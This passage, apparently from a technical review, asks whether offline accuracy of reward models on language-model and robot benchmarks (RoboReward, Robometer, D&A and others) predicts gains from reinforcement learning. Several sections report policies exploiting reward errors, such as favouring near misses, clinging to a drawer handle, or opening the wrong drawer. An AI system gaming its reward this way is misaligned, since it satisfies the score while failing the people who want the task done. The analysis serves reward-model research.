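RewardBench 2 was the worse guide for all four policies. On OLMo, the reward model with the highest accuracy on its prompts produced the smallest gain of the 13.

Noise may explain some of the weak correlations. The 13 accuracies on the training prompts all lie between 78% and 86%, and each has a standard error of nearly two percentage points because it comes from 500 pairs. Most of the gains are also close together. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another data set, another stand-in for the true reward and a GPT judge.

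But noise can't explain the collapse of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and harm-aware accuracy didn't predict it. On that policy, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward scored 85.0%, the same as a reward model that produced a respectable gain.

### Including the initial policy in the test

The result of training depends partly on the initial policy, so a single accuracy score can't show which reward model is best for every policy. A ranking test can take the policy into account without training it. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts, which is enough to estimate both the reward variance and the average score required for harm-aware accuracy. A developer can store the responses and score them with each later candidate reward model.

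Labelling pairs of the policy's own responses costs more, but it measures accuracy on text that the policy writes. In the Pythia experiment, one of the five learned reward models was trained without any of these responses. It was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback, at 76.2%, but the least accurate on the policy's responses, at 58.7%, and it produced the smallest early gain.

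## RoboReward: offline accuracy that tracked robot training

Accuracy was often a weak guide to the result of training for language models, but *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer match for robots. In three simulated tasks, the accuracy of its reward models on held-out runs correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the trained policies. Accuracy here means how close the scores are to the correct ones, not how often the reward model ranks pairs correctly.

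### Lift, Can and Square

RoboReward is a pair of reward models that take a video of a whole run and the instruction, and output a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Before building the dataset for these models, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on three simulated robot-arm tasks from Robomimic: Lift (picking up a cube), Can (moving a can to a bin) and Square (fitting a square nut over a peg).

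Each policy was a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into actions, and was first trained to imitate demonstrations. A method called DSRL then improved it with reinforcement learning, leaving the original policy frozen and learning which noise to feed it.

The first experiment compared three kinds of reward, each given once at the end of a run:

- success, scored 0 or 1
- continuous progress, from 0 to 1
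- discrete progress, from 1 to 5

Lee and colleagues labelled runs with the simulator's true reward and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to predict the labels from video. Averaged over three seeds, the learned discrete and continuous progress rewards trained policies nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal. The learned success reward did much worse. They chose discrete progress for RoboReward because people can label it more consistently than continuous progress.

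A progress score can reward the wrong thing even if it contains no errors. A policy that always stops just short of success scores 4. One that succeeds 60% of the time and achieves nothing otherwise averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, so training would favour the policy that never succeeds. This did no visible harm in Robomimic, probably because the policies could learn to finish the tasks reliably.

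The correlation comes from the second experiment, in which Lee and colleagues saved the discrete-progress model at several stages of its training and included the original Qwen2.5-VL without fine-tuning. They measured each version's error on held-out runs, then used that version to train policies on all three tasks until performance levelled off.

The paper doesn't report the number of versions, so the precision of the 0.83 correlation is hard to judge. For example, four versions on three tasks would give 12 points and, if the points were independent, a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.95. Differences between tasks may also contribute to the correlation. If Square is hard both to judge and to perform, accuracy and success will both be lower on it, even if neither affects the other.

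### Small errors instead of correct order

Lee and colleagues use the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one:

mean absolute error = (sum of |predicted score − correct score|) ÷ (number of runs)

The following invented reward models each score five runs whose correct scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Predicted scores | Mean absolute error | Ranking accuracy |
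|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 1.08 | 100% |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.20 | 0% (all ties) |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.40 | 90% |

Score error is the stricter test because perfect scores always give a perfect ranking, but a perfect ranking can come from inaccurate scores. The second model ranks every pair correctly, yet its scores are almost as far off as those of the third model, which gives every run a 3.

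The sizes of the gaps matter in training, as in the example of the car that was better left parked. Unlike ranking accuracy, score error also limits ε, the average error in return differences in the earlier regret bound. When each run gets a single undiscounted score, ε is at most twice the mean absolute error.

However, a model with a low but nonzero error can still rank runs badly. The fourth model has a small error but scores the near miss above the success. If 90% of runs deserve a 1 and the rest a 5, a model that gives every run a 1 has an error of only 0.4, even though its scores don't distinguish success from failure at all.

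Score error also counts some harmless faults. For example, subtracting one point from every run's score gives an error of 1 but doesn't change which policy is best if there is no discounting. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that a reward can be useful without being calibrated.

### Two tasks on a real robot

Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues made additional failure examples from them. They paired successful videos with instructions that the robot had not followed, and cut other videos short. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples and compared 22 models on 2,831 test examples that people had checked.

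The larger, 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had the lowest error, at 0.665. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, came 11th with 0.906. Lee and colleagues used each model to train a WidowX robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward models. For comparison, they also trained the arm with a person marking each run as a success or a failure. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

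| Reward used in training | Error on the benchmark | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model trained a much better policy on both tasks. But a comparison of two reward models is weak evidence of how well the benchmark would order the other 20. Gemini Robotics-ER also made errors that would mislead any learner. It gave 5 out of 5 to a run that left the drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

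### Why accuracy may have predicted the result

Lee and colleagues tested whether accuracy and training results go together, but not why. The explanations below are conjecture.

The reward models ranged from untrained to fully trained, and as with RewardBench 2, this wide range probably raised the correlation. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around the line is even, reward models whose accuracies varied a third as much would show a correlation of about 0.44 instead of 0.83. Recalculating the correlation without the weakest versions would test this explanation and require no new training runs.

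The versions also differed mainly in how long they had trained. Reward models from different developers can have the same average error but make quite different mistakes.

Another likely reason is that the tasks stayed the same. The reward models were trained on runs of Lift, Can and Square, and the policies then trained on those same tasks, so no unfamiliar objects or instructions could cause scoring errors. Results on one source of data don't always carry over to others. When Lee and colleagues left out the extra examples of failure, the smaller RoboReward model's error hardly changed on RoboArena, a collection of real policy runs on one type of robot (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them), but its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

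The held-out runs may also have resembled the behaviour that training produced. DSRL can only choose among actions that the frozen policy would produce from some noise, so it has less freedom to find strange behaviour than the training that taught the Reacher arm to spin. But this restriction isn't enough by itself. In one set of experiments, Luo and colleagues let training choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences, and 11 of the 20 runs still made the robot act on the wrong object more often.

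Finally, each run received only one score, at the end, so a policy couldn't collect the same reward repeatedly, unlike the arm that clings to the drawer handle.

### Robot reward models whose rankings matched training

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of their reward model on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They measured ranking accuracy with a form of Kendall's tau that treats a tie as halfway between right and wrong.

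| What the reward model learned from | Correlation of score with time in successful runs | Ranking of runs | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful runs | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| The same, plus failed runs | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

On two new tasks, with five seeds each, policies learned fastest with the third version. That version also came first on every measure, so the result doesn't show which measure matters. Correlation with time is the least convincing measure, since any score that rises during a video does well on it.

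On a real robot, Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% on one task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With the smaller RoboReward model, the success rates reached 55% and 20%. Robometer also ranked new recordings better, scoring 0.64 to RoboReward's 0.50. RoboReward often gave its top score for picking up the wrong object.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which was trained to judge finished runs but here also had to give rewards during a run and decide when to end it. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 robot reward models in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and found that these abilities are separate. RoboReward was good at filtering finished runs but the worst at noticing lost progress.

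The two kinds of test can also give different answers about which reward model is better. The larger RoboReward model has a lower score error than the smaller one (0.665 against 0.845), but the smaller one ranked Robometer's test runs slightly better (0.50 against 0.47). The test sets also differ, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason for the different results.

*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests several reward models on both ranking and robot training. Its method, also called D&A, has a vision-language model describe a video without knowing the robot's instruction, then judge the description against that instruction. On the paper's own ranking benchmark, D&A scored 0.67, Robometer 0.56 and TOPReward, which like D&A needs no robot data, 0.24. When a robot was trained to put fruit in a bowl, D&A raised its success rate from 10% to 100%, while with TOPReward the rate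 ended at 5%. TOPReward also gave high rewards for picking up an ice cream cone.

In another task, a robot had to take a particular book from a shelf. The reward models selected the best parts of 150 recordings for a policy to imitate. Robometer's middling score was not enough here. Both it and TOPReward did poorly, while a policy that imitated all the recordings remained competitive.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compares groups of tasks instead of reward models. Across four groups in LIBERO, policies gained least from training in a group where both reward models had judged recorded runs poorly. The groups differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that offline accuracy tracks training gains.

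### Where good scores did not predict training

The clearest disagreement comes from *The Right Kind of Wrong*, which tested Robometer and four versions of it fine-tuned on different kinds of failure by using each to train a real robot on three tasks. Across the 15 combinations of reward model and task, success after training had a correlation of 0.40 with the reward model's ranking score and 0.24 with its ability to separate successes from failures. Neither correlation is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the first is about −0.14 to 0.76, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

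The tests did identify the worst combination. In a cup-stacking task, the original Robometer predicted about 50% progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training with its rewards cut the success rate from 45% to 5%.

Several features of the study would weaken a correlation. The researchers had used the same ranking benchmark to choose how much data to fine-tune each version on, so few poor reward models remained. The benchmark's runs came from two policies other than the one they trained. Every training run also used a person's success labels alongside the reward model, so training had some useful signal even when the reward model was poor. With 20 trials per combination, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

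*Dream2Reward* (2026) reports a worse failure with another reward model, Robo-Dopamine, on a simulated task of closing a microwave. The 20% of saved policies that Robo-Dopamine scored highest had an average success rate of 0.5%. A version of Robo-Dopamine scored 0.45 in Liang and colleagues' ranking test for Robometer, only slightly below the two RoboReward models.

RoboReward's low error didn't prevent this kind of problem either. When Luo and colleagues used the larger model to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, the success rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 11.6 points. Before training, the model had given successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, equivalent to 4.8 out of 5.

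Under RoboReward's scoring rules, a run where the robot handles the wrong object should get a 1. Wrong-drawer failures made up 14% of the initial policy's runs and added about 0.5 to the model's average error across all of that policy's runs. By comparison, the model's average error from all causes on its own benchmark was 0.665. Measuring the model's error on the initial policy's runs would probably have given a warning before training began.
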